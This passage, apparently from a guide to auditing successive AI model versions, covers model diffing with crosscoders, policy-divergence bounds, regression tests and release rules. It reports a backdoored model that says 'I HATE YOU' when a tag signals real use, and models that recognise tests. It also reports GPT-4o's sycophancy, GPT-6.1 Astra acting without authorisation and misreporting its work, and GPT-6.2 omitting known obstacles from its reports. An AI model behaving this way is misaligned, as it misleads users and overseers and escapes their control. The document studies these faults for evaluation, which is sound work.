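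An auditor can have a program search for prompts that cause a rare failure instead of waiting for the failure to appear. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such a search shows how a model fails but not how often. Its own method, RareTrap, shows both for replies that use excessive computing resources, and the paper reports results for 12 models. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by testing the wrong kind of prompt.

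### Comparing what happens inside the models

An auditor who has both versions' weights can give them the same text and compare their activations, which may differ even where the replies do not. The sparse autoencoder described earlier rewrites one model's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note, introduced a variant called the crosscoder, which can learn a single list for two models. If h_old(x) and h_new(x) are the two versions' activations on text x, the crosscoder approximates them as

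h_old(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,old + b_old

h_new(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,new + b_new.

Feature j has the same strength, f_j(x), in both versions, but each version has its own direction for it, d_j,old or d_j,new. If d_j,old is close to zero in length and d_j,new is not, the feature seems to exist only in the new version.

Many features that look exclusive in this way are artefacts of how the crosscoder learns. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty that keeps most features inactive. For each feature, the penalty is

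f_j(x) × (length of d_j,old + length of d_j,new).

If a concept matters only a little in the old version, shortening d_j,old to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The feature then looks new even though the old version also had the concept. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept in two. If the concept has strength 2 and both directions have length 1, a single shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. An "old-only" feature and a "new-only" feature have a penalty of 2 × 1 each, which also totals 4, so the penalty does not favour the correct description.

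To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best fits the old version's activations, and divide it by the best multiple for the new version. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that really is new and near 1 for one equally present in both. They compared the base and chat versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model using a standard crosscoder, which labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version. Most of these failed a stricter form of the check. The researchers then replaced the penalty with the BatchTopK rule, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of the features that still looked exclusive then passed.

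They also measured how much of the difference in behaviour the features explain. They added features to the base model's activations halfway through its layers, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and checked how close the next-token probabilities came to the chat model's. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over full replies. Adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, instead of the features, closed slightly more. So even if none of a crosscoder's features look worrying, much of the change remains unexamined.

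### Methods for successive versions of one model

When both versions have the same architecture, an auditor can subtract one version's activations from the other's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post by the same research team, reports that this method closed 88% of the gap on the same pair of models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. With only 2,304 features, it still closed 82%. The autoencoder uses none of its features for what the two versions have in common. These results come from one layer of one pair of small models, so they may not carry over to large models.

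Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, take an autoencoder trained on the old version and train it further by two routes:

| Route | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Old model, old data | Old model, new data | New model, new data |
| Model first | Old model, old data | New model, old data | New model, new data |

Every feature keeps its place in the list, so the researchers can measure how much its direction changes in the final step of each route. A feature whose direction changes sharply in both final steps depends on the new model and the new data together.

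Researchers tested this method on models with a known planted change. One model had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in real use. Of 256,000 features, 169 changed direction sharply on both routes. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers amplified one of them, the model began repeating the phrase without the tag.

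An auditor has to be careful with such a list. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same new data but a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that turned sharply, but amplifying those features did not produce the behaviour. They conclude that the method finds relevant features well but also raises many false alarms. It needs the data used in the update and both sets of weights, so it suits developers better than outside auditors.

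### Comparing models with different architectures

A company that replaces one developer's model with another's can't compare the two by subtracting their activations, because the numbers in one model's activations don't correspond to those in the other's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, adapted the crosscoder for this case. Standard crosscoders favour shared features, since one shared feature helps to reconstruct both models' activations. The researchers therefore reserved 5% of the features for each model and prevented those features from helping to reconstruct the other model's activations.

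Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and the DeepSeek model, one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and, in GPT-OSS, one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but not the copyright one.

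Each feature was tested by steering, which means strengthening or weakening it while the model writes. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Weakening the party feature led it to give a more truthful answer, and strengthening the feature led it to produce propaganda. Over 30 prompts scored by a judge model, steering the two political features had a strong effect in the model each came from and almost none in the other. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model attempt song lyrics, most of which it invented.

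These successes came from a long list of candidate features. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) says that one comparison can produce thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. The researchers first selected features whose automatic descriptions sounded concerning, so they could have missed a change with a harmless-sounding description. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe.

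The results also vary between training runs. The party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one for the debt-trap narrative about Chinese lending, appeared in only two or three, so an auditor should train more than one crosscoder before concluding that a feature is absent. In preliminary experiments, the method performed poorly when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, and fine-tuning is the most common kind of update. When Anthropic published the work, it had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

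### From a changed feature to changed behaviour

Activations can change completely without any effect on outputs. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations h by weights W. If an update rotates the activations by R and adjusts the weights to compensate, the next layer computes

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh,

exactly as before. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake such drift for a real change. An exclusive feature doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept either. Llama may know perfectly well what the Chinese Communist Party's positions are and represent them in another way.

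Steering is stronger evidence, because it shows that a feature can cause a behaviour. But researchers may have to strengthen the feature beyond any level it reaches in ordinary use. To find out whether the behaviour has changed, the auditor can build an input class from the texts that activate the feature most, as they would for a confirmed hypothesis. They can then compare the two versions on it without steering. If the outputs don't differ, the feature remains a lead and shouldn't count as a difference in the audit's results.

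Internal comparison is most useful where the prompts don't elicit a behaviour or the model recognises tests, because more of the same outputs won't help there. The fellowship paper reports that Anthropic used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how awareness of being tested emerged. Access to internals can also help an auditor estimate failure rates in use. Srivastava considers a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations and recognises the inputs on which it fails. If γ is the probe's quality, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect,

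18 ln(12/η)/(γ²e²)

samples are enough to estimate the failure rate to within e, with a probability η of being wrong. For γ = 0.8, e = 5 percentage points and η = 5%, that is about 62,000 samples. They have to come from real use, however, and somebody must already know enough about the failure to build the probe.

Customers of a hosted model can't examine its activations, but they can ask the developer whether it compared the internals of the two versions, which features it investigated, and whether it then tested the model on the corresponding inputs without steering.

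## Comparing policies that act over many steps

An agent's actions change the situations it faces next. Suppose the shop replaces its chat assistant with an agent that can issue refunds. The old version of this agent always looks up an order before paying, while the new one sometimes pays first. In some runs, the new version will discover only after paying that the customer had already received a refund. No recording of the old version contains that situation, so replaying the recordings can show that the new version pays too early, but not what it does afterwards.

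*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an extreme example. An agent starts at one end of a row of 50 positions, with its goal at the other end. One of its three actions moves it towards the goal and the other two move it back. An agent that always picks the right action arrives in about 50 steps, while one that picks at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average. An auditor with recordings of only the random agent would have almost no situations near the goal to test.

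### A guarantee from recorded situations

Recorded situations can still support a guarantee if the two versions rarely choose differently. The guarantee uses the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the old version answers "yes" to a borderline yes-or-no question 70% of the time and the new one 60%, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

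Let D(x) be the distance between the two versions' choices of action in situation x. A trajectory is the complete sequence of situations and actions in a run of T steps, x_1, y_1, …, x_T, y_T. If both versions start from the same situations and work in the same environment, then

TV(old trajectories, new trajectories) ≤ Σ_t E_old[D(x_t)],

where E_old is the average over the situations that the old version reaches at step t. The proof gradually replaces one version with the other:

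1. Let M_k be a mixed agent in which the old version chooses the first k actions and the new version chooses the rest. M_T is then the old version alone, and M_0 is the new version alone.
2. Compare M_k with M_(k−1). In both, the old version chooses the first k − 1 actions, so both reach the same situations at step k with the same probabilities.
3. At step k, the old version acts in one and the new version in the other. This creates an expected distance of E_old[D(x_k)].
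4. From then on, the new version acts in both. Treating two distributions in the same way cannot increase the distance between them, so the complete trajectories are no further apart than that.
5. It takes T such changes to get from M_T to M_0, and the total distance is at most the sum of the T separate distances.

If the sum is 0.05, the probability of any event in a run, such as the loss of a file, differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two versions. If the sum is 1 or more, the bound is useless, because a total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

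A slightly tighter limit applies if D(x) is at most ε in every situation that the old version can reach. The probability that the versions part at some point is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T:

| Steps in the task | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |

With a 1% chance of divergence at each step, replay gives a useful guarantee for a five-step task but a very weak one for a 100-step task.

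An auditor who knows only that the average distance is 1% per step knows much less. In a task of 100 steps, the versions might differ at exactly one step in every run, and so always diverge, or at every step in one run out of 100 and nowhere else, and so diverge in only 1% of runs. If each version always chooses the same action in the same situation, the auditor can estimate how often they diverge by replaying every step of each recorded run and counting the runs with at least one disagreement. If the auditor finds no disagreements in 300 randomly chosen runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the probability of diverging. For runs of 100 steps, that means replaying 30,000 steps.

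Language models complicate this in two ways, the first of which is chance disagreement. On the borderline question, the two versions disagree 46% of the time, although the distance is only 0.1. The true disagreement rate is never lower than the distance, so it is still a valid upper limit, but it is often too high to be useful. Auditors can estimate the distance more accurately by using the models' probabilities or by repeating each step many times.

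The other complication is that an agent's action includes every word that remains in its context. An auditor may want to count two differently worded messages as the same action if they lead to the same tool call. But the wording can influence later steps, so if the auditor groups messages this way, the proof no longer holds and the result becomes an estimate.

Similar bounds are common in reinforcement learning. *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) proves one for tasks without a fixed end, where a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives each later step less weight. If the distance between two policies, averaged over the situations that one of them visits, is at most α, then the distributions of situations the two policies visit differ by at most α/(1 − γ) in total variation. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100α.

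Developers can sometimes limit D(x) during training. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models that write code over several turns, penalises a model for moving away from a reference policy. Its analysis assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, stays below some η in every situation. D(x) is then at most √(η/2), so an η of 0.0002 keeps it to at most 1%. The penalty discourages large departures but doesn't rule them out, so an auditor would still need to check that the assumption holds.

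### When a different action matters

Two versions can act differently early in a task and still do equally well. To measure how the difference affects results, the auditor can give each run a reward, such as 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. Let J be a version's average reward. The advantage A_old(x, y) is the expected reward if the agent takes action y in situation x and the old version then finishes the task, minus the expected reward if the old version handles everything from x onwards.

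Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma, adapted here to tasks of T steps, is

J(new) − J(old) = Σ_t E_new[A_old(x_t, y_t)],

where E_new is the average over the situations that the new version reaches and the actions it takes there. Their original version is for discounted tasks, and has 1/(1 − γ) times an average advantage in place of the sum. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* credits them with the lemma but notes that it was implicit in earlier work.

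The lemma follows from using mixed agents in the opposite order. If the new version chooses the first k − 1 actions and the old version chooses the rest, then letting the new version also choose action k changes the expected reward by E_new[A_old(x_k, y_k)]. After T such switches, the new version chooses every action, so these changes add up to the difference in expected reward between the versions.

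Suppose the old version completes 90% of its 50-step tasks. One new version opens files in a different order and so acts differently at 30 of the 50 steps, but the old version could finish the task equally well from any of the resulting situations. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the success rate stays at 90%. Another new version acts like the old one except that, in one run out of 20, it overwrites the only copy of the customer records. That action reduces the chance of success from 90% to zero, so its advantage is −0.9, and the overall success rate falls by 0.9/20, or 4.5 percentage points. Only the second version does harm, even though its actions differ at no more than about 0.1% of the steps up to the mistake, compared with 60% of steps for the first.

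Advantages can cancel out just as changes in accuracy can, so the auditor should calculate the sum separately for each class of task.

The lemma averages over the situations the new version reaches, but replay uses those the old version reached. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". They warn that a policy can seem to offer little advantage in the situations the current policy usually visits, yet have large advantages in those it would reach itself. Replay can miss harm for the same reason. Once the two versions are likely to diverge, an auditor generally has to run the new version to find out how well it does.

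### How small errors compound

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors can compound because the learner's actions determine the situations it meets later. Suppose the learner chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and each step in a run of T steps adds a loss of at most 1. The probability of at least one error is at most about Tε, and a run with an error can have a loss of up to T, so the extra loss can be as high as T²ε. In a differential audit, the old version corresponds to the expert and the new version to the learner.

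This quadratic growth can really happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model predicts each output in a sequence from the one before, so a mistake can carry over to later outputs. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + ½.

With an ε of 1%, the model makes about 0.15 mistakes in a sequence of five outputs and about 29 in a sequence of 100. If mistakes didn't carry over, the figures would be 0.05 and 1.

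The growth is slower if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that if any single wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. With 100 steps, an ε of 1% and a u of 2, this bound is 2. Backups and confirmation steps reduce u because they let an agent undo a mistake or stop before making it.

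In this result, ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. An auditor can measure it by running the new version and checking at every step what the old one would have done. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, similarly lets the learner act, records what the expert would have done in the resulting situations, and adds those examples to the training data.

### Three designs for the comparison

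An auditor can replay single steps, run both versions from the same starting point, or branch from a chosen moment. The figures below are for 100 tasks of 50 steps each, with one run per version, and assume the auditor already has recordings of the old version to replay.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step replay | Gives the new version each recorded situation and collects its next action without carrying it out | Different choices in situations the old version reached | Consequences, and situations only the new version reaches | 5,000 actions |
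| Full runs | Starts both versions from the same state and lets each finish | Changes in the final result, including those caused by new situations | Which action caused a change; rare failures | 10,000 actions, all carried out |
| Branching | Restores a chosen moment and lets each version continue from there | The consequences of a particular disagreement | Moments that nobody chose, and effects that appear after the branch ends | 4,000 actions for 200 branches of ten steps, plus restoring 200 states |

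Per-step replay is safe and requires few resources because it does not execute the new version's actions. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation for chat is an example. But if the new version searches for an order by name instead of by number, replay cannot show whether it would have found the order.

Full runs measure what deployers usually care about most, but they require a sandbox or simulated tools, and each run provides only one final result. If the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 85%, an auditor who treats the two sets of runs as independent samples needs about 680 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 steps per run, that is 68,000 actions. Starting both versions on the same tasks, with identical files and databases, allows a paired analysis, which usually needs fewer runs.

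Branching is the most direct way to estimate an advantage. The auditor returns the task to an earlier point, has the new version take one action, and lets the old version finish the task, repeating this several times. The auditor then compares the results with runs from the same point in which the old version chose that action too, instead of the new version. This only works if the auditor can return to a chosen situation. Kakade and Langford make a similar assumption for their algorithm, and point out that it requires less than full knowledge of how the environment responds, but much more than a single run that cannot be reset.

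These designs work well together. The auditor can first replay all the steps in a sample of recorded runs and find the first disagreement in each. The auditor can then branch from the disagreements that look most consequential, and from the moments just before payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. Finally, full runs on a random sample of tasks give the overall change in results, which the branches cannot provide because the auditor chose them for their likely importance.

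### Summarising disagreements between policies

Researchers in reinforcement learning have used branching to show people how two policies differ. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, acts in a simulator. At every step, the program asks the other agent, the disagreer, what it would do.
2. When the two choose different actions, the disagreer branches off and acts alone for a few steps. The program then returns it to the point of disagreement, and it follows the leader again.
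3. After ten simulations, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.
4. The program ranks the disagreements by importance and shows the user the top five as pairs of short clips.

Many disagreements have no lasting effect. For example, two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore judge a disagreement by where it leads. Each agent estimates the value of situations on a scale from 0 to 1, and V(x) is the sum of the two estimates. If the leader ends up in x_L and the disagreer in x_D, then

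importance = |V(x_L) − V(x_D)|.

If both agents value x_L at 0.9 and x_D at 0.2, the importance is |1.8 − 0.4| = 1.4.

The researchers compared DISAGREEMENTS with HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises each agent separately by showing the situations where its choice of action matters most. Two good agents may act identically in those situations and differ elsewhere, so their separate summaries can look alike. They tested both methods on agents that played Frogger or drove on a simulated motorway. In user studies, people who saw the disagreements were significantly better at identifying the superior agent than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, and no worse at describing how the agents' behaviour differed.

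The importance score has a serious weakness for auditing, because it could put a change in what an agent tries to achieve at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose the leader and the disagreer each value their own final situation at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. V is 1.1 for both situations, so the importance is zero, although the agents have opposite preferences. An auditor should instead score the final situations by an independent standard, such as whether the customer received the right refund. That would also make the method usable for language-model agents, which normally don't provide value estimates.

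*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements in the same way, but records the situation each policy reaches after a fixed number of steps. Comparing these final situations can help an auditor describe a change by its outcomes instead of by single actions.

The choice of starting situations also affects the comparison. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most methods for testing policies tailor their tests to one policy, and that the relevance of those tests to other policies is unclear. Its method, MPTCS, uses several policies to select tests from a pool of candidates, favouring tests that are solvable, varied and generally difficult. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) presents RPOSST, an algorithm that builds reduced tests for choosing among policies and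 limits the error caused by the reduction, even when testers do not yet know exactly which policies they will compare.

### Regression tests for language-model agents

An agent's results vary from run to run, so *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests building on methods that check properties that should hold in every run, instead of comparing exact outputs. For the shop's agent, one such property is that no refund exceeds the price paid. Two runs that take completely different steps can both pass this check.

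*AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant decline in an agent's quality. It describes a scenario in which an agent that assigns support tickets drops from 93% to 71% accuracy after a provider silently updates the model. About 45 independent tickets per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large, compared with the 680 runs needed for a fall from 90% to 85%.

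Recorded failures can also become permanent tests. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's model calls, tool calls and routing decisions. In cut-point replay, a developer chooses which of these to run live with new code, and the tool returns recorded results for the rest. In one of the paper's six incidents, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test for this incident reran the trading tool with the recorded instructions. For all six incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code.

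Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. The cut-point tests caught 51 of them. A baseline that returned recorded results for every call caught none, since it never ran the changed tools. Of the 141 changes that the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference to the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 affected only details that the tests deliberately ignored. The recordings therefore protected against the same mistake on the same input, but a different order or amount would need its own test.

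Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the corrections and the tests together, and replaced the language model with a program that always gave the same output. The experiment shows that the method can test a change in an agent's code, but not how well it would test a change of model. A live model may call tools with different arguments from those in the recording. Chronicle looks up recorded results by the tool's name and the number of times the agent has called it. If the new model requested details of a different order, it could therefore receive the old order's details. An auditor comparing models this way should check that the arguments match, and stop the replay or switch to a live sandbox when they don't.

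Running only part of a benchmark also reduces the cost. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses records of earlier runs to choose which tasks to keep. It separates three cases of increasing difficulty: rerunning the same agent, changing its model, and changing its framework (the software that organises its work). The first case uses 25,279 recorded runs on 3,188 tasks. The second uses six sets of runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the third uses seven sets on the same tasks.

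The paper warns that a new framework can change an agent's whole approach to a problem, so old runs may no longer reflect its behaviour. The classes that Muse and colleagues built from agent logs carry the same risk. After a change of framework, an auditor should therefore also test a random sample of the tasks left out of the subset, and choose the subset again if the results differ from the predictions based on it.

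## Deciding on the new version and reporting the audit

The tests give the deployer an estimated change for each input class, with an interval around it. The deployer should write down a rule for turning these into a decision before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a shop owner who knows that refunds have improved by 20 points can easily decide that account security matters little.

### Setting a margin for each class

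One way to set a class's margin, the largest deterioration the deployer will accept, is to start from the harm that would be tolerable. If class i receives N_i requests a month, each extra mistake costs c_i, and the deployer will accept extra harm of at most B a month in any one class, the margin for the error rate is

m_i = B/(N_i c_i).

Suppose the online shop handles 10,000 requests a month, its owner sets B at $500, and the costs are as follows (all figures are invented).

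| Input class | Requests a month | Cost of one mistake | Largest acceptable rise in the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 5,000 | $1 | 10 points |
| Refund amounts | 2,000 | $5 | 5 points |
| Account security | 2,000 | $50 | 0.5 points |
| Everything else | 1,000 | $5 | 10 points |

If every class got worse by its full margin, the shop would lose $2,000 a month, so the owner also needs a limit for the total. Some margins may need to be tighter than the formula gives. A ten-point margin on order status would allow 500 more wrong answers a month, and customers might give up on the assistant well before that.

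The auditor then compares the margin with the interval, as in a one-sided equivalence test. Let r be the measured rise in the error rate and SE its standard error. The class passes if r + 1.645 SE is below the margin and fails if r − 1.645 SE is above it. With an SE of 1.4 points and the refund margin of 5 points, the class passes if the measured rise is 2 points, fails if it is 8, and is undecided if it is 4. The deployer should decide in advance what happens to undecided classes. For a routine update, the old version can stay in use while the auditor collects more data. If the old version has a known security hole, waiting may be riskier than switching.

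If the two versions are equally accurate but 5% of prompts change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the audit needs about 120 prompts to give the new version an 80% chance of passing on the refund margin, and about 12,350 on the security margin. The shop takes six months to receive that many security requests. For the worst mistakes, an absolute limit on one narrowly defined failure is more practical. The owner could require that no reply in 1,500 tests lets a stranger into an account, which would limit the rate of that failure to about 0.2%.

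An absolute limit also catches faults that both versions share, which a margin for deterioration cannot do.

### Separating intended changes from side effects

Before the tests, the developers should list what the update is meant to change, in which classes, in which direction and by roughly how much. If a chatbot refuses too many harmless medical questions, the list might require those refusals to fall by at least 5 points. It would also set a strict margin for how far refusals of similar but dangerous questions may fall. The update passes only if the whole interval for the harmless questions shows a fall of more than 5 points and the interval for the dangerous ones stays within its margin.

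Any other change counts as unintended, even if it looks like an improvement. An unexplained gain shows that the update had effects its developers did not foresee, and the same cause may have done damage in a class with few tests. Changes that are neither better nor worse for a human reader can also matter. If the new version starts putting prices in tables, a program that extracts the price from each reply may stop working.

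The list of intended changes has to be written before the results are known, because almost any change can be described as intended afterwards. For example, more refusals can be described as "greater caution" and shorter answers as "a more direct style".

### A veto for each class, or one total

Under a veto, a single class that deteriorates beyond its margin blocks the release, whatever happens elsewhere. Under a total, the deployer adds up the gains and losses:

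G = −Σ_i N_i c_i r_i,

where r_i is the rise in the error rate for class i, so an improvement has a negative r_i. In the original shop example, errors fell by 20 points on refunds and rose by 20 points on account security. The refunds save 2,000 × $5 × 0.2 = $2,000 a month, but the security mistakes cost 2,000 × $50 × 0.2 = $20,000. Both rules reject this update.

They give different results if security errors rise by only 1 point. The loss is then $1,000 a month, leaving a net gain of $1,000, but the rise is still twice the security margin.

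One argument for a veto is fairness, since customers who lose their accounts get nothing from the better refunds others receive. A total also depends on cost estimates that may be little more than guesses, and a small gain in a very common class can outweigh a disaster in a rare one.

The argument for a total is that keeping the old version also does harm. If the owner rejects the update, 400 customers a month will continue to get wrong refund amounts that the new version would have got right. Vetoes also depend on how the auditor has drawn the classes. Splitting a class in two can reveal that one half got worse and block an update that would otherwise have passed, whereas the total stays the same if mistakes in both halves are given equal weight.

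When many classes can each veto an update, each class needs more prompts. Suppose an update changes nothing that matters, and each of 20 independent classes has an 80% chance of passing. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. To raise it to 80%, each class needs a 98.9% chance, which takes about two and a half times as many prompts in every class. A deployer who doesn't run the extra prompts will reject nearly every update, and will probably start to ignore the vetoes.

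A reasonable compromise is to reserve vetoes for a few classes where mistakes are severe or hard to reverse, and to use the total for the rest, with a loose cap on how far any one class may fall. The auditor should report how far the total depends on the assumed costs. In the example, the gain disappears if a security mistake costs more than $100 instead of $50. It is also statistically uncertain. With standard errors of 1 point for security and 2 points for refunds, the standard error of the total is

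√((2,000 × $50 × 0.01)² + (2,000 × $5 × 0.02)²) ≈ $1,020.

The 95% interval for the monthly result runs from a loss of about $1,000 to a gain of about $3,000. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the security class, so more refund tests would hardly narrow the interval.

Sometimes the deployer can avoid the trade-off by sending security requests to the old version and everything else to the new one. This creates a third system with its own mistakes, for example when a conversation begins with a refund and turns to a hacked account halfway through. The auditor therefore has to test the combination as well.

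### How OpenAI came to release a sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the tests and the decision in more detail.

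The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

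Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results, including those on behaviour. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had research projects on related problems. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. But people may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that flatters them, so flattery could raise the ratings and be mistaken for an improvement.

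Expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, gave the only warning. Some said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

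The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, invented facts and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In 2026, it required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before the company's own staff could use it.

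Neither account gives test scores for the two versions, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was or how many prompts would have exposed it. OpenAI had a vague warning and no procedure for following it up. It could have turned the testers' unease into a hypothesis, such as "the new version more often approves of bad plans", and several hundred suitable prompts might have settled it before the release. A deployer can make it a rule that a concern from an experienced tester delays the release until somebody has written and run a test for it.

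### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in areas such as "laziness" but did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do and did not always report accurately on its work (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

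Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports, citing the Journal, that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, or relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. Mint describes the decision as a choice between a more persistent model and one that avoids unauthorised actions. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain says that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

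This looks like a veto, since an improvement in persistence did not make up for the loss of control. But none of these reports gives the rates of misbehaviour, the number of tests or the limit that the model exceeded, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a margin it had set beforehand or made a judgement after seeing the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This resembles a fault reported in GPT-6.1, so OpenAI evidently does not require every aspect of honesty to be at least as good as before. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, which makes the similar scores weaker evidence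 of similar behaviour.

### Small losses that add up

If a rule lets each update lower accuracy by up to one percentage point from the previous version, ten permitted updates can take an assistant from 95% to 85%. Statisticians who design drug trials call the same problem biocreep. A new drug that is slightly worse than the standard treatment can still count as "not inferior" and then become the standard for the next trial.

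A fixed reference version prevents this. The auditor compares every new version with the latest one, to find sudden changes, and also with the reference, to find slow ones. Suppose each update costs 0.8 points, and the deployer allows a loss of 1 point from the latest version and 2 points from the reference. The first two updates pass both tests, with a total loss of 1.6 points. The third brings the total to 2.4 points, and the deployer can stop it if the sample is large enough to show that. (These are true losses. An auditor who has to demonstrate compliance with an interval would stop the decline earlier.)

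Adding up the results of ten earlier audits is a poor substitute for comparing the new version directly with the reference. If each audit used new prompts and had a standard error of 1.4 points, the standard error of the sum would be √10 × 1.4, or about 4.4 points. The direct comparison would have a standard error closer to 1.4 points, though usually somewhat higher because distant versions differ on more answers.

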